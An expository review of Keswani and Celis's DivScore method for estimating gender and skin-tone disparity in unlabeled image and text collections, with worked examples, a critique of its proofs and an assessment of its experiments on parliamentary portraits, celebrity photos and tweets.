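# Keswani and Celis on auditing the diversity of unlabeled collections with representative examples

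## The problem of measuring who appears in an unlabeled collection

*Auditing for Diversity using Representative Examples* (2021), by Vijay Keswani and L. Elisa Celis, then both at Yale University, appeared at KDD, a data-mining conference. It presents a way to estimate the shares of two social groups in a large set of images or texts when nobody has recorded which item belongs to which group. Their method, DivScore, compares the items in the set with a small number of examples whose group is known, and the same examples can be reused for the next set. One user they have in mind is an auditor, independent of the company that owns the data, who wants to know how many women appear in the image results for many different searches. Image search is the motivating case, but Keswani and Celis ran their experiments on portraits of parliamentarians, photographs of celebrities and posts from Twitter.

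### Disparity

Call the set under audit the collection, S. A protected attribute is a social characteristic such as gender, skin tone or dialect, and Keswani and Celis give it two values, 0 and 1. Every member of the collection has one of the two values, but the auditor does not know which. The quantity the auditor wants is the disparity, the share of group 0 minus the share of group 1:

d(S) = |S₀| / |S| − |S₁| / |S|

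Here |S| is the number of members in the collection, and |S₀| and |S₁| are the numbers in each group. Disparity runs from −1, when everyone belongs to group 1, to 1, when everyone belongs to group 0. Equal shares give 0. (For an attribute with more than two values, Keswani and Celis suggest using the gap between the largest group and the smallest.)

Keswani and Celis give the example of the top 100 Google image results for "CEO" in 2019, which included around 89 images of men and 11 of women. With women as group 0, the disparity is 0.11 − 0.89 = −0.78. It is negative because women are the smaller group, and its magnitude is the gap between the two groups' shares.

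This figure is an ordinary count, not a test of DivScore. Keswani and Celis credit it to their earlier paper, *Implicit Diversity in Image Summarization* (posted in 2019, published in 2020). For that study they collected Google's results for 96 occupations in December 2019 and paid crowd workers to label them. That paper gives averages over the occupations but no separate count for CEO. Only about 61 percent of the images received a gender label, which is a reason to read "89 and 11" as rounded shares. Workers could answer "not applicable" or "cannot determine" where a picture showed a cartoon, a hidden face or several people. The definition of disparity doesn't cover such pictures, so an auditor has to remove them before auditing real search results.

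A disparity of 0 also means only that a collection has equal shares of women and men, which may not match the occupation it depicts. According to the University of Washington's *Who's a CEO?* (2015), women made up 11 percent of the people in Google's image results for CEO in July 2013 (a separate count found the same share in 2019) and 27 percent of actual CEOs in the United States. The disparity was therefore −0.78 in the results and −0.46 in the profession. For authors, it was −0.50 in the results and +0.12 in the profession, so most of the people pictured were men although most actual authors were women. An auditor who wants to know whether a search engine distorts an occupation needs both disparities, and a method like DivScore supplies only the one for the search results.

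### Why the shares matter

The 2013 figures come from Kay, Matuszek and Munson (2015), *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations*. They downloaded the top 100 Google images for each of 96 occupations and had three crowd workers label every image. They then compared the 45 occupations with clean enough labels to federal labor statistics. The average skew was modest: for an occupation where women hold half the jobs, their model predicts that women will appear in about 45 percent of the images, with a confidence interval of roughly 39 to 48 percent. They also found some statistically weaker evidence that the results exaggerate stereotypes, making a mostly male occupation look more male than it is.

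The University of Washington reported that the share of women in the pictures was within five percentage points of the actual share for nearly half of the occupations. CEO was one of the inaccurate cases. This pattern is a reason to run cheap audits on many collections, because an average hides the inaccurate cases and nobody knows beforehand which searches they are.

Image search results may influence people's beliefs about who works in an occupation. Kay and colleagues asked participants what share of an occupation's workers were women, then two weeks later showed them image results with a manipulated gender balance and asked again. The manipulated results accounted for about 7 percent of the second estimate. This is a small effect from a single exposure, and the study did not follow participants for longer. A later and much larger study in *Nature* also found evidence of an influence.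 In its experiment, summarized in Scimex's *Online images aren't keeping up when it comes to addressing gender bias*, 450 people looked up occupations in either Google News or Google Images, and those who searched for images were more likely to report gender biases afterwards.

The skew persists. *Campaigning through the lens of Google* (2025), an audit of searches made before the 2023 Swiss federal elections, found that women were on average 38.7 percent of the people in image results for candidate queries in a first wave of data collection and 39.1 percent in a second. With women as group 0, those are disparities of about −0.23 and −0.22. The share of women in the image results was only weakly correlated (0.12) with their share on the official candidate lists.

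*Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) describes online pictures of this kind as a substantial part of the training data of current image generators. The generators' output is also skewed. In *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (2025), 61 percent of 965 generated images showed men, with 93 percent for stereotypically male professions and 22.5 percent for stereotypically female ones. Skewed training images may not fully explain these figures, but Celis and Keswani cite a case with a direct link, in which image generators trained on public pictures of engineers mostly produced white men in hard hats.

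Group shares leave out some differences in how a collection portrays people. For example, a collection with equal numbers of young women and older men has a gender disparity of 0, despite the age difference. Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025), in *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, found that women look younger than men across nearly 1.4 million online images and videos, although the US workforce shows no systematic age difference between them. In their experiment with 459 people, googling images of occupations strengthened this bias in participants' beliefs and hiring preferences.

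### Three ways to count, and what is wrong with them

The obvious way to find the disparity is to label everything. Keswani and Celis object that this takes too long by hand and costs too much with paid crowd workers. It is certainly possible: Guilbeault and colleagues analyzed 657,035 Google images, covering 3,495 social categories, in which human coders had classified gender and age. The trouble is that such a count describes the results on the day somebody collected them. When Celis and Keswani wanted to know whether Google's occupational results had changed since 2013, they had to begin again, with 9,600 new images, three responses for each and about 620 participants. (The share of women had risen from 37 to 45 percent.)

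An auditor can do less labeling by drawing a random sample from the collection, labeling only that, and reporting its disparity as the random-sample estimate. Keswani and Celis accept that this is reasonable for a single collection, but they object that each new collection needs a fresh sample and fresh labels. At fifty labels per search, auditing 96 occupations takes 4,800 labels, and the next audit requires new labels again. They add that a fixed sample works poorly when members join or leave the collection. This second objection seems weaker, since an auditor could sample only the new members and remove those who left, so the case for DivScore rests mostly on the number of collections.

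The remaining option is to have a classifier guess each person's group and then count the guesses. Keswani and Celis object that training a new classifier requires a large labeled dataset, which may not exist, and that an existing classifier may have its own biases. In earlier work, they found that an off-the-shelf gender classifier was wrong about 30 percent of the time on the occupational images. On a set of celebrity photographs, however, the automatic labels were 95 percent accurate. The objection therefore applies much more to the mixed images that a web search returns than to clear pictures of faces.

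### Resemblance as a number

Keswani and Celis measure how closely each item resembles known examples of each group, which is easier than determining which group the item belongs to. To make this comparison, a computer needs each item as a list of numbers, called a feature vector, which a model already trained for another purpose can produce. For images, Keswani and Celis used VGG-16, an image-recognition network trained on a large public set of photographs called ImageNet. They ran each picture through the network, took 4,096 numbers from one of its last layers, and compressed these to 300. For Twitter posts, they used Word2Vec, a model that gives every word its own vector, and averaged the vectors of the words in each post.

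Two feature vectors count as similar when they point in nearly the same direction. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between them,

cos(x, y) = (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

where x · y is the sum of the products of matching entries and ‖x‖ is the length of x. Take the short vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3). Their product is 12 + 12 = 24, each has length 5, and the cosine is 24/25 = 0.96. For (3, 4) and (6, 8) it is 1, since the second is just the first made twice as long. For (3, 4) and (−4, 3), which stand at right angles, it is 0. Keswani and Celis add 1 to the cosine so that similarity is never negative. In their image work, Celis and Keswani had preferred the cosine to other measures precisely because it ignores length, which is useful when the pictures come from different sources.

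This formula does not include gender or skin tone. Two portraits may score highly because both sitters wear dark suits in front of a blue curtain. A single comparison is therefore poor evidence about anyone's group, and any method based on resemblance has to average over many comparisons, which helps only if such incidental similarities cancel out. The method also still depends on a model trained by other people. If VGG-16 represents some difference between people only weakly, the similarity scores will also reflect it weakly, so Keswani and Celis's concern about inherited bias in classifiers applies here in a weaker form.

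### From choosing to measuring

Before DivScore, Celis and Keswani first used a handful of examples to guide the selection of images. In their summarization task, an algorithm had to search a large collection and pick a few dozen pictures that fit a query such as "doctor" and also showed a mixture of people. They gave the algorithm a control set of visibly varied pictures, with between 8 and 25 images in most of their tests.

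Suppose the control set has twelve pictures, six of women and six of men, and the summary should have 48. The algorithm can choose those 48 without anyone labeling the collection. For each control picture, it ranks the whole collection by a score that gives equal weight to closeness to the query and closeness to that control picture, then takes the best four, skipping duplicates.

On the occupational images, this raised the share of pictures that go against an occupation's gender stereotype from 30 percent in Google's top results to 45 percent. The chosen images matched the query less closely, with an average similarity of 0.38, against 0.48 for Google's. Women made up half of the people in the control set but averaged only 35 percent of the chosen images. Control sets made for the occupational images worked badly on the celebrity photographs, an early sign that the examples have to come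 from the same kind of material as the collection.

Keswani and Celis (2020), in *Dialect Diversity in Text Summarization on Twitter*, extended the procedure to text. Standard summarization algorithms tended to pick too few posts in African-American English, even when such posts made up half the collection. With a control set of 28 posts, divided equally between African-American and White English, one of these algorithms produced summaries with 40 percent African-American English from an evenly split collection. The correction did not always work. For posts containing the word "funny", the share of African-American English in another algorithm's summaries fell from 6 percent to 4 percent.

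Results like these are good enough for choosing a summary, because 40 percent is better than what the algorithm did before. Measurement requires more accuracy. An auditor who mistakes a group's share of 50 percent for 40 percent will report a disparity of −0.2 instead of 0, because underestimating one group's share by 10 points also overestimates the other's by 10.

The need to measure diversity came out of the first project. Celis and Keswani wrote that the great strength of their approach, working without labels, was also a weakness, because without labels it is hard to tell whether the summary really became more diverse. They suggested asking human evaluators. In the 2021 paper, Keswani and Celis use the control set to measure diversity. They ask whether a control set T, usually with equal numbers from each group, is enough to approximate d(S) for an unlabeled collection S. The control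 set now needs labels, which it did not need for the image summaries, because the estimate depends on whether the collection is closer, on average, to the examples from group 0 or to those from group 1.

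## How the score is computed and what is proved about it

To give a disparity, DivScore has to scale the difference between the two average similarities. Suppose that a collection of CEO pictures has an average similarity of 1.04 to the women in the control set and 1.31 to the men. The difference, −0.27, correctly suggests that most of the pictures show men, but it does not give their share, because its size also depends on how well the feature vectors separate women from men. Keswani and Celis take the scale from the control set, where the groups are known.

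### From similarities to shares

Write T₀ and T₁ for the examples from group 0 and group 1. The auditor first computes three averages inside the control set:

- l, the average similarity between an example in T₀ and an example in T₁
- u₀, the average similarity between two different examples in T₀
- u₁, the average similarity between two different examples in T₁

With 25 examples from each group, l is an average over 625 pairs, and u₀ and u₁ are averages over 300 pairs each. The algorithm leaves out comparisons of an example with itself. Every picture is perfectly similar to itself, so including these comparisons would make each group look more uniform than it is.

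The auditor then compares every member of the collection with every example. This gives sim(S, T₀), the average similarity between the collection and the group 0 examples, and sim(S, T₁), the same average for group 1. The last steps are

s₀ = (sim(S, T₀) − l) / (u₀ − l)

s₁ = (sim(S, T₁) − l) / (u₁ − l)

DivScore = s₀ − s₁

sim(S, T₀) should be about l if nobody in the collection belongs to group 0, and about u₀ if everybody does. So s₀ measures how far along the range from l to u₀ sim(S, T₀) falls, which estimates group 0's share of the collection.

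Keswani and Celis do not spell out the derivation, but it is short. Let f be the share of group 0. A fraction f of the collection has average similarity u₀ to the examples in T₀, and the remaining 1 − f has average similarity l. The expected value of sim(S, T₀) is therefore f·u₀ + (1 − f)·l. Subtracting l leaves f·(u₀ − l), and dividing by u₀ − l leaves f. The same steps give 1 − f for s₁. The score is f − (1 − f) = 2f − 1, which is the disparity.

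Take the CEO results, with women as group 0 and f = 0.11, and assume for illustration that l = 1 and u₀ = u₁ = 1.35. Then

sim(S, T₀) = 0.11 × 1.35 + 0.89 × 1 = 1.0385

sim(S, T₁) = 0.11 × 1 + 0.89 × 1.35 = 1.3115

Rescaling gives s₀ = 0.0385 / 0.35 = 0.11 and s₁ = 0.3115 / 0.35 = 0.89, so the score is −0.78, which is the correct value.

The separate scales for the two groups matter when one group is more uniform than the other. Suppose u₀ is 1.45 and u₁ is 1.25, perhaps because the women's portraits resemble one another more than the men's do. A collection with equal numbers of women and men has similarities of 1.225 and 1.125. Dividing the difference between these similarities by the average gap of 0.35 would give a disparity of 0.29. Algorithm 1 instead divides 0.225 by 0.45 and 0.125 by 0.25, gets one half both times, and returns a disparity of 0.

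This correction makes the score sensitive to small errors when a group is very varied. If u₁ were only 1.02, the algorithm would divide by 0.02, and a small error in sim(S, T₁) would dominate the score. Even with larger gaps, the division magnifies errors. An error of 0.01 in one of the collection's two similarities moves the score by 0.01 / 0.35 = 0.029 if the gap is 0.35, and by 0.125 if the gap is 0.08. Those are roughly the gaps that Keswani and Celis measured for gender and skin tone on their parliamentary portraits.

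The formulas do not force s₀ and s₁ to lie between 0 and 1 or to add up to 1. An auditor can therefore check the two estimated shares by adding them, though Keswani and Celis do not propose this. If the sum is 0.8 or 1.2, at least one estimate is wrong.

### What the derivation assumes

The derivation uses averages from the control set for people in the collection. This is legitimate only if a woman in the collection looks, statistically, like a woman in the control set. Keswani and Celis call a control set domain-relevant if, for every feature vector x and for both groups z,

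p_data(x | z) = p_control(x | z)

p_data(x | z) is the probability distribution of feature vectors within group z in the collection, and p_control(x | z) is the corresponding distribution in the control set. The groups' shares may differ between the collection and the control set, and usually do. The condition rules out, for example, using full-body photographs to audit a collection of portraits.

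Statisticians call this assumption label shift. Lecestre (2025), in *Non-asymptotic analysis of label shift quantification*, illustrates it with a test for a disease. During an epidemic, a larger share of the people tested are ill, but the symptoms of the illness are the same as before, so data from earlier patients can still help estimate the new share. Lecestre adds that the groups' distributions must be linearly independent, since otherwise different shares could produce the same data. For two groups, this means that the distributions must differ.

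DivScore requires a particular kind of difference, the similarity gap. Let μ_same be the expected similarity of two people drawn independently from the same group, and μ_diff the expected similarity of two people drawn from different groups. Keswani and Celis call a similarity measure a γ-similarity metric if

μ_same − μ_diff ≥ γ

for some γ that is at least 0. Their theorem needs γ to be above 0 and, for simplicity, takes μ_same to be the same in both groups. The definition concerns averages only. It allows many individual women to resemble particular men more than they resemble other women.

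When every feature vector is scaled to length 1, the gap under cosine similarity is half the squared distance between the two groups' average vectors. Two groups can differ and still have no gap, for instance if they have the same average but one is more spread out. In that case, DivScore could not measure the groups' shares, however many examples the auditor labeled.

Keswani and Celis add 1 to the cosine to make similarities non-negative, which only their proof requires. The 1 does not affect the score. Every numerator and denominator in Algorithm 1 is a difference between two similarities, so the constant cancels.

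### Running time and updates

Computing the score takes time proportional to |S| · |T|. With a control set of 50 examples, a collection of 500 pictures requires 25,000 comparisons and a collection of a million requires 50 million, which an ordinary computer can still do quickly. The values l, u₀ and u₁ depend only on the control set, so the auditor can compute them once and reuse them in later audits.

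Cosine similarity also allows a shortcut that Keswani and Celis do not mention. Once the vectors of the picture and the examples are scaled to length one, the average cosine between a picture and 25 examples equals the dot product of the picture's vector and the average of the examples' vectors. Each picture therefore needs only two dot products, one for each group of examples, whatever the size of the control set.

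If somebody adds a picture x to the collection, the auditor can update each average without starting again:

new sim(S, T₀) = (|S| · old sim(S, T₀) + sim(x, T₀)) / (|S| + 1)

Suppose the 101st CEO picture shows a woman with the average similarities of her group, 1.35 to the women and 1 to the men. The collection's averages become 1.0416 and 1.3084, and the score rises from −0.78 to −0.762, which matches the true disparity of 12 women and 89 men. To remove a picture, the auditor subtracts its contribution. Neither change requires a new label, as long as new pictures still come from the same kind of material.

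### The guarantee

The derivation gives the right answer on average, but an auditor has only one control set, which may be unrepresentative by chance. Keswani and Celis try to bound the resulting error in two steps, assuming that the control set contains the same number of randomly sampled examples from each group.

Lemma 3.2 is about a single member of the collection. It states that if x belongs to group 0, then for any δ > 0 the difference sim(x, T₀) − sim(x, T₁) lies within

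(μ_same − μ_diff) ± δ · (μ_same + μ_diff)

with probability at least 1 − 2e^(−δ²·μ_diff·|T|/6) · (1 + e^(−δ²·γ·|T|/6)). The same holds for group 1 with the two halves of the control set exchanged. The proof uses a Chernoff bound, a standard limit on the chance that an average of independent numbers lands far from its expected value. This chance falls exponentially as the number of examples grows. The lemma therefore implies that an average over enough examples is good evidence about anyone's group.

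Theorem 3.3 extends this to the whole collection. Keswani and Celis apply the lemma to every member, add up the chances of failure, and choose δ so that the total is about 0.1:

δ = √( 6 · log(20|S|) / (|T| · min(μ_diff, γ)) )

Averaging over the members then gives their result. With probability of about 0.9, the difference sim(S, T₀) − sim(S, T₁), divided by μ_same − μ_diff, is within

δ · (μ_same + μ_diff) / (μ_same − μ_diff)

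of the true disparity. The division here is by the true gap, which an auditor does not know. Algorithm 1 uses an estimate of the gap from the control set, and the theorem leaves out the error in that estimate.

Because the size of the collection matters only through a logarithm, Keswani and Celis conclude that a control set of c · log|S| examples is sufficient, for an appropriate constant c. When the collection grows from 500 items to 5 million, log(20|S|) only doubles, and so does the control set needed for the same δ.

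### Putting numbers into it

The constant in the theorem's error bound is too large for the bound to be informative in the portrait experiment. The paper doesn't include the following calculation, which uses only the theorem's formula and the experiment's settings. With |S| = 500, |T| = 50 and γ = 0.35, the formula gives δ ≈ 1.8. Taking μ_diff = 1 and μ_same = 1.35 as before, the bound on the error is 1.8 × 2.35 / 0.35, or about 12. Disparity ranges only from −1 to 1, so always reporting 0 would guarantee an error of at most 1.

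Strictly, the proof does not cover this case. Its form of the Chernoff bound holds only for δ up to 1 and requires similarities between 0 and 1, as in the definition of the γ-similarity metric, whereas 1 plus the cosine ranges from 0 to 2. Halving all the similarities would fix the range and leave DivScore unchanged, but it would raise the guaranteed error from 12 to 17.

Keswani and Celis concede that the bound is loose. For gender in the portraits, they report a theoretical error of 5 and observed errors of no more than 0.5. Their figure of 5 matches neither the δ nor the error calculated above, but it is also far outside the possible range.

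A useful guarantee, with an error of 0.1, would require a control set of about 710,000 labeled examples to audit a collection of 500. The "appropriate" constant c is then more than 100,000. When γ is smaller than μ_diff, the required number of labels grows roughly as 1/γ³, so halving γ multiplies it by about eight.

The requirement can be reduced because the γ inside δ is unnecessary. The last factor in the lemma's probability is never more than 2, so using μ_diff alone, with log(40|S|) in place of log(20|S|), keeps the 0.9 probability and makes the requirement grow as 1/γ². The requirement is still about 270,000 examples.

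### Individuals and averages

The proof of Lemma 3.2 has a more serious problem. Keswani and Celis take a fixed person x in group 0 and state that the expected similarity between x and a random example from T₀ is μ_same. But the definition of μ_same averages over two random people, so the expected similarity for a particular x can differ from it.

Suppose half the women's pictures are studio headshots and half show women in business suits. The headshots have an average similarity of 1.49 to women in general and 0.72 to men. For the pictures in suits, the averages are 1.21 and 1.28. Over all women the averages are 1.35 and 1, so the gap is 0.35 as before. By the lemma, sim(x, T₀) − sim(x, T₁) should approach 0.35 for every woman as the control set grows, but for a woman in a suit it approaches −0.07. Adding more examples will not correct this. The proof of Theorem 3.3 also fails, because it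 relies on the lemma for every member of the collection.

The estimate can still be accurate, because it uses only the average of the individual differences. If half of the women in the collection are in suits, as in the population, their low values and the high values of the headshots average out to 0.35, which is all the derivation of 2f − 1 requires. A valid proof should therefore bound the error of the averages directly, without requiring every person to resemble the right group.

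Such a proof has to account for dependence among the comparisons. With 500 pictures and 25 examples there are 12,500 comparisons, but each example appears in 500 of them, so one odd portrait in the control set affects all 500. *Concentration Inequalities for U-Statistics* (Pitcan, 2017) surveys the standard solution. An average over all pairs from two independent samples satisfies the same kind of bound as an average of k independent pairs, where k is the size of the smaller sample, here 25. This bound has no log|S| term, but enlarging the collection beyond 25 pictures doesn't improve it, because k is then the size of the control set.

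A second route uses an older method, kernel mean matching, which finds the mixture of the two labeled groups whose average feature vector is closest to the collection's average. By a few lines of algebra, when u₀ = u₁ the method gives the same answer as DivScore, cut off at −1 and 1, apart from the treatment of examples compared with themselves. In *Label Shift Quantification with Robustness Guarantees via Distribution Feature Matching*, Dussap, Blanchard and Chérief-Abdellatif (2023) prove an error bound for a family of methods that includes kernel mean matching. The bound shrinks as either sample grows and is proportional to 1/√Δ, where Δ measures the separation of the groups. For two groups, Δ is half the squared distance between the group averages, which is the similarity gap. The number of labels needed then grows only as 1/γ.

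The table compares error bounds on the disparity for a collection of 500 members, using 50 labels. Each bound holds with about 90 percent probability. The figures are calculated from the published formulas, with μ_diff = 1. The last row is for labeling 50 random members of the collection itself.

| Guarantee | Gap of 0.35 | Gap of 0.08 |
|---|---|---|
| Theorem 3.3 of Keswani and Celis | 12 | 97 |
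| Bound on averages over pairs, from Pitcan | 3.1 | 14 |
| Bound of Dussap and colleagues | 5.5 | 12 |
| Random-sample estimate | 0.35 | 0.35 |

The sounder bounds are much smaller than the bound in Theorem 3.3, especially when the gap is narrow, but none of them is informative with 50 labels. They allow for the worst case, in which similarities vary across their whole range, and the similarities between real feature vectors probably vary much less. So the theory supports the claims that more examples and a wider gap reduce the error, but the actual accuracy has to be measured by experiment. For a single collection, the random-sample estimate has a much better guarantee for the same number of labels.

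All of these DivScore bounds also assume domain relevance. In a variant of the women-in-suits example, a collection has equal numbers of women and men, but every woman wears a suit, while the men match the control set. The collection's similarities are then 1.105 to the control set's women and 1.315 to its men. The estimated shares are 0.3 and 0.9, and the score is −0.6 instead of 0. A careful auditor could notice the problem because the shares add up to 1.2 instead of 1. But if the women's average similarity to men were 1.14 instead of 1.28, the shares would be 0.3 and 0.7, and the auditor would have no such warning that the score of −0.4 was wrong.

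Some mismatches are harmless. Dussap and colleagues show that the error caused by a shift in a group's average vector depends mainly on the direction of the shift. For DivScore with u₀ = u₁, a shift at right angles to the line between the two group averages cancels out. For example, a new background would cause no error if it made all the women's portraits more similar to the women and the men in the control set by the same amount. The suits cause error because they move the women's pictures toward the men's, and a larger control set with the same mixture of headshots and suits would not change that error.

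## Choosing the examples and testing the score

Keswani and Celis ran their most detailed experiments on PPB-2017, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, which contains official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) assembled it for *Gender Shades* to test commercial gender classifiers, which misclassified darker-skinned women most often. The portraits are unusually uniform in pose and lighting. Of the members, 44.6 percent are women and 46.4 percent have darker skin, meaning types IV to VI on the six-type Fitzpatrick scale that dermatologists use.

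### Random examples

Every portrait has gender and skin-tone labels, so Keswani and Celis could build collections whose disparity they knew. They split the portraits at random into 200 for control sets and 1,070 for collections. From the larger part they drew collections of 500 in which the share of group 0 (women, or people with darker skin) was 0, 10 percent, 20 percent and so on up to 100 percent. From the smaller part they drew a control set of 50, half from each group. They compared the pictures' VGG-16 feature vectors and ran the whole procedure 100 times with a new split and a new control set each time. (The larger part has only about 477 women on average, so a collection of 500 women would need some repeated portraits. The paper does not explain how they handled this, but it should hardly affect the results.)

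For gender, the average score was close to the true disparity whatever the mix of women and men in the collection, and the scores varied little from run to run. The similarity gap was about 0.35. The only error size Keswani and Celis state in words is an upper limit of 0.5. An error that large would matter to an auditor, because a collection with equal numbers of women and men could be scored as 75 percent women. Typical errors must have been smaller, given how little the scores varied.

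For skin tone, the gap was only 0.08. The average score was again close to the truth, but the standard errors were large. Keswani and Celis limited the vertical axis of their charts to between −1.5 and 1.5 to keep them readable, and some error bands ran past those limits. Since they describe all the gender errors as low, these bands must belong to skin tone. Disparity can only range from −1 to 1, so the bands include impossible values. An auditor has one control set, so their score could be far from the truth even though the average over a hundred sets is accurate.

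Even the gap of 0.08 may overstate how well the method separates skin tones. By Buolamwini and Gebru's counts, about 97 percent of the darker-skinned people pictured are from the three African parliaments, and about 87 percent of the lighter-skinned people are from the three European ones. If the African and European portraits differ in their backgrounds or cameras, some of the gap comes from those differences and would disappear on pictures from elsewhere. The gender test does not have this problem, because the share of women is almost the same on both continents.

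Other researchers cannot easily look into this. Keswani and Celis published their code, but according to the Algorithmic Justice League's *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades*, the original portraits are no longer available because the GDPR, a European privacy law, now protects many of them.

### Two methods that did better on skin tone

The random-sample estimate, which Keswani and Celis call IID-Measure, had lower error than DivScore for skin tone. This is unsurprising because the estimate uses no feature vectors, so labeling 50 members of the collection gives the same accuracy whether the attribute is easy or hard for VGG-16 to represent. Keswani and Celis did not adopt IID-Measure because it needs new labels for every new collection.

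That objection does not apply to their other baseline, a self-training method called SS-ST, which starts from the same 50 labeled examples as DivScore. For each picture, it subtracts the average similarity to the group 1 examples from the average similarity to the group 0 examples. It takes the five pictures with the largest differences in either direction, assigns each to the group it resembles more, and adds them to the control set as if these guesses were true labels. It then repeats the process with the larger control set. After 100 rounds, it has assigned all 500 pictures, and it reports the disparity of its guesses.

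Keswani and Celis found that SS-ST was more biased than DivScore with random examples but had lower error overall. Wrong guesses would explain the bias, because they pull SS-ST's result toward 0. If it misjudged 10 percent of each group, it would give a collection of only women a disparity of 0.8 instead of 1. The lower error also makes sense. SS-ST counts people, so its result always lies between −1 and 1, while DivScore can return values far outside that range when it divides by a gap near 0.08.

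Keswani and Celis reject SS-ST as infeasible for their later tests because its running time grows with the square of the collection's size. This is hard to accept for the Twitter test, where the collections held 1,000 posts. A program that compares only the newly added examples in each round needs about 550,000 comparisons for such a collection, against 50,000 for DivScore, and an ordinary computer can do either almost instantly. SS-ST did better on the one attribute where random examples worked badly, and it requires the same amount of labeling, but the paper never tests it again.

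### Choosing distinctive examples

Keswani and Celis respond to the skin-tone result by choosing the examples instead of drawing them at random. The auditor first labels an auxiliary set U, which is larger than the control set will be. In the portrait experiment it consists of the 200 portraits set aside for control sets. Algorithm 2 then gives each candidate x its own similarity gap. For a candidate from group 0 this is

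γ(x) = (average similarity of x to the rest of U₀) − (average similarity of x to U₁)

where U₀ and U₁ are the two groups within U. A woman has a large γ(x) if her portrait resembles the other women's portraits much more than it resembles the men's.

Taking the 25 highest values from each group could produce 25 nearly identical pictures. The algorithm therefore picks one example at a time and penalizes candidates that resemble an earlier pick. At each step it adds the candidate with the highest value of

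γ(x) − α · (greatest similarity of x to an example already chosen from its group)

and it stops when it has half the control set, then does the same for the other group. The number α, which the auditor sets, determines how much near-duplicates count against a candidate. Keswani and Celis adapted the rule from Maximal Marginal Relevance, a method for avoiding repetition in search results and summaries.

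Suppose the algorithm has chosen Anna's portrait and is considering two more. Beth's has a gap of 0.58 and a similarity of 1.8 to Anna's. Carla's has a gap of 0.40 and a similarity of 1.3. With α = 1, Beth's scores 0.58 − 1.8 = −1.22 and Carla's scores 0.40 − 1.3 = −0.90, so the algorithm chooses Carla's. With α = 0.1, the scores are 0.40 and 0.27, so it chooses Beth's.

Keswani and Celis report that on the portraits, with α = 1, the gap rose from 0.35 to 0.96 for gender and from 0.08 to 0.34 for skin tone. There is some doubt about what these new figures measure. The printed formula for the gap of a chosen set takes, for each group, the group's similarity to its own examples and subtracts the other group's similarity to *its* own examples. Averaged over the two groups, this is always 0. Keswani (2023), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making with Stakeholder Participation*, his Yale dissertation,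 repeats the formula unchanged. The intended quantity is surely same-group minus cross-group similarity:

γ(T) = ½ [sim(P₀, T₀) − sim(P₀, T₁)] + ½ [sim(P₁, T₁) − sim(P₁, T₀)]

Here P₀ and P₁ are the members of each group in general, and T₀ and T₁ are the chosen examples.

But this quantity cannot reach 0.96 for gender. With feature vectors of length 1, it equals half the dot product of the difference between the two groups' average vectors and the difference between the averages of the chosen examples. The first difference has length √(2 × 0.35) ≈ 0.84 when the ordinary gap is 0.35, and the second has length at most 2, so no choice of examples can raise the gap above 0.84. Keswani and Celis may have measured the gap among the chosen examples themselves, which can be larger. If so, the figures overstate the improvement in telling ordinary women from ordinary men.

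### A steadier estimate with a possible bias

Choosing the examples made the scores steadier, and the standard error for skin tone fell substantially. One reason is that DivScore divides by the gap, so a wider gap magnifies errors less.

However, the average score no longer matched the true disparity. Keswani and Celis describe the result as a "possibly-biased but tighter approximation". They say the bias arises because the chosen examples are not a random sample of their groups.

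The mechanism is easiest to see in Algorithm 1, which takes its scale from similarities inside the control set. Suppose, for illustration, that the chosen women have an average similarity of 1.8 to one another and 0.8 to the chosen men, with the same figures for the men. Ordinary women are less distinctive, so their averages are 1.45 to the chosen women and 0.95 to the chosen men. For a collection made up entirely of women,

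s₀ = (1.45 − 0.8) / (1.8 − 0.8) = 0.65

s₁ = (0.95 − 0.8) / (1.8 − 0.8) = 0.15

and the score is 0.5 instead of 1. A collection of only men gets −0.5. The algorithm expects a collection of women to resemble the chosen women as closely as they resemble one another, and ordinary women don't.

When the chosen examples of both groups are equally distinctive, as they are here, the score is the true disparity multiplied by a ratio. The ratio is the gap between ordinary people and the chosen examples (0.5) divided by the gap among the chosen examples (1.0), so the score is half the true disparity. The penalty on near-duplicates counteracts this shrinkage because it lowers the similarities among the chosen women, which reduces the denominator. With a large enough α, the ratio could exceed 1, and the score would then exaggerate the disparity.

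A lower standard error is therefore weak evidence of accuracy, because dividing everything by a larger number makes the scores vary less and also moves them toward 0. The real gain in the example is that ordinary people's similarity to the two halves of the control set differs by 0.5, up from 0.35 with random examples.

An auditor could probably remove most of the bias without new labels, though Keswani and Celis do not try this. The auxiliary set contains labeled people whom the algorithm did not choose as examples. Their average similarities to the chosen examples would give the right scale, here from 0.95 to 1.45, and the collection of women would then score 1. Holding back part of the auxiliary set for this step would be safer, because the algorithm picks examples that fit the people it compares them with.

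Keswani and Celis also write that their theoretical analysis carries over to chosen examples, with the larger gap in place of the old one. It doesn't carry over as it stands, because Theorem 3.3 assumes that the examples are independent random draws from their groups, and Algorithm 2 deliberately picks unusual ones.

Keswani and Celis also varied the size of the control set and found that it took fewer chosen examples than random ones to reach a low error. However, the auditor still has to label the whole auxiliary set. On the portraits, they ran this comparison only on collections with a disparity of 0, where a bias that multiplies the disparity would not show up because any multiple of 0 is 0. Their test on Twitter posts is more informative because the disparity was −0.826, and the chosen examples did better there too.

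### Celebrity photographs and Twitter posts

The portrait collections are also an easy test because Keswani and Celis drew the women in each collection at random from the same pool as the women in the control set, and did the same for the men. Domain relevance therefore holds by construction, and the test measures only the error from having few examples. It cannot show what happens when the women in a collection differ from those in the control set.

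Keswani and Celis tested the score on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs with tags for gender and for features such as eyeglasses or a mustache. They took about 20,000 of the photographs and 29 of the tags, treated the photographs with a given tag as one collection, and estimated the gender disparity of each collection. In each of 25 repetitions, they set aside an auxiliary set of 500 photographs and chose a control set of 50 from it, either at random or with Algorithm 2. They used the same control set for all 29 collections.

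Women who wear eyeglasses are not a random sample of women, so domain relevance may fail here. An auditor of image search would have the same problem, because the women in pictures of construction workers differ from women in general. Even so, the score with chosen examples was close to the true disparity for almost all the tags, and its error was smaller than with random examples. This is the best evidence in the paper that a single control set can serve many collections. *FACET* (2023), which introduces a later fairness benchmark for computer vision, criticizes many of CelebA's tags, such as "attractive" and "chubby", as subjective and potentially harmful. This criticism matters little for the test, because the tags only determine which pictures form a collection, and any grouping with known gender labels would work.
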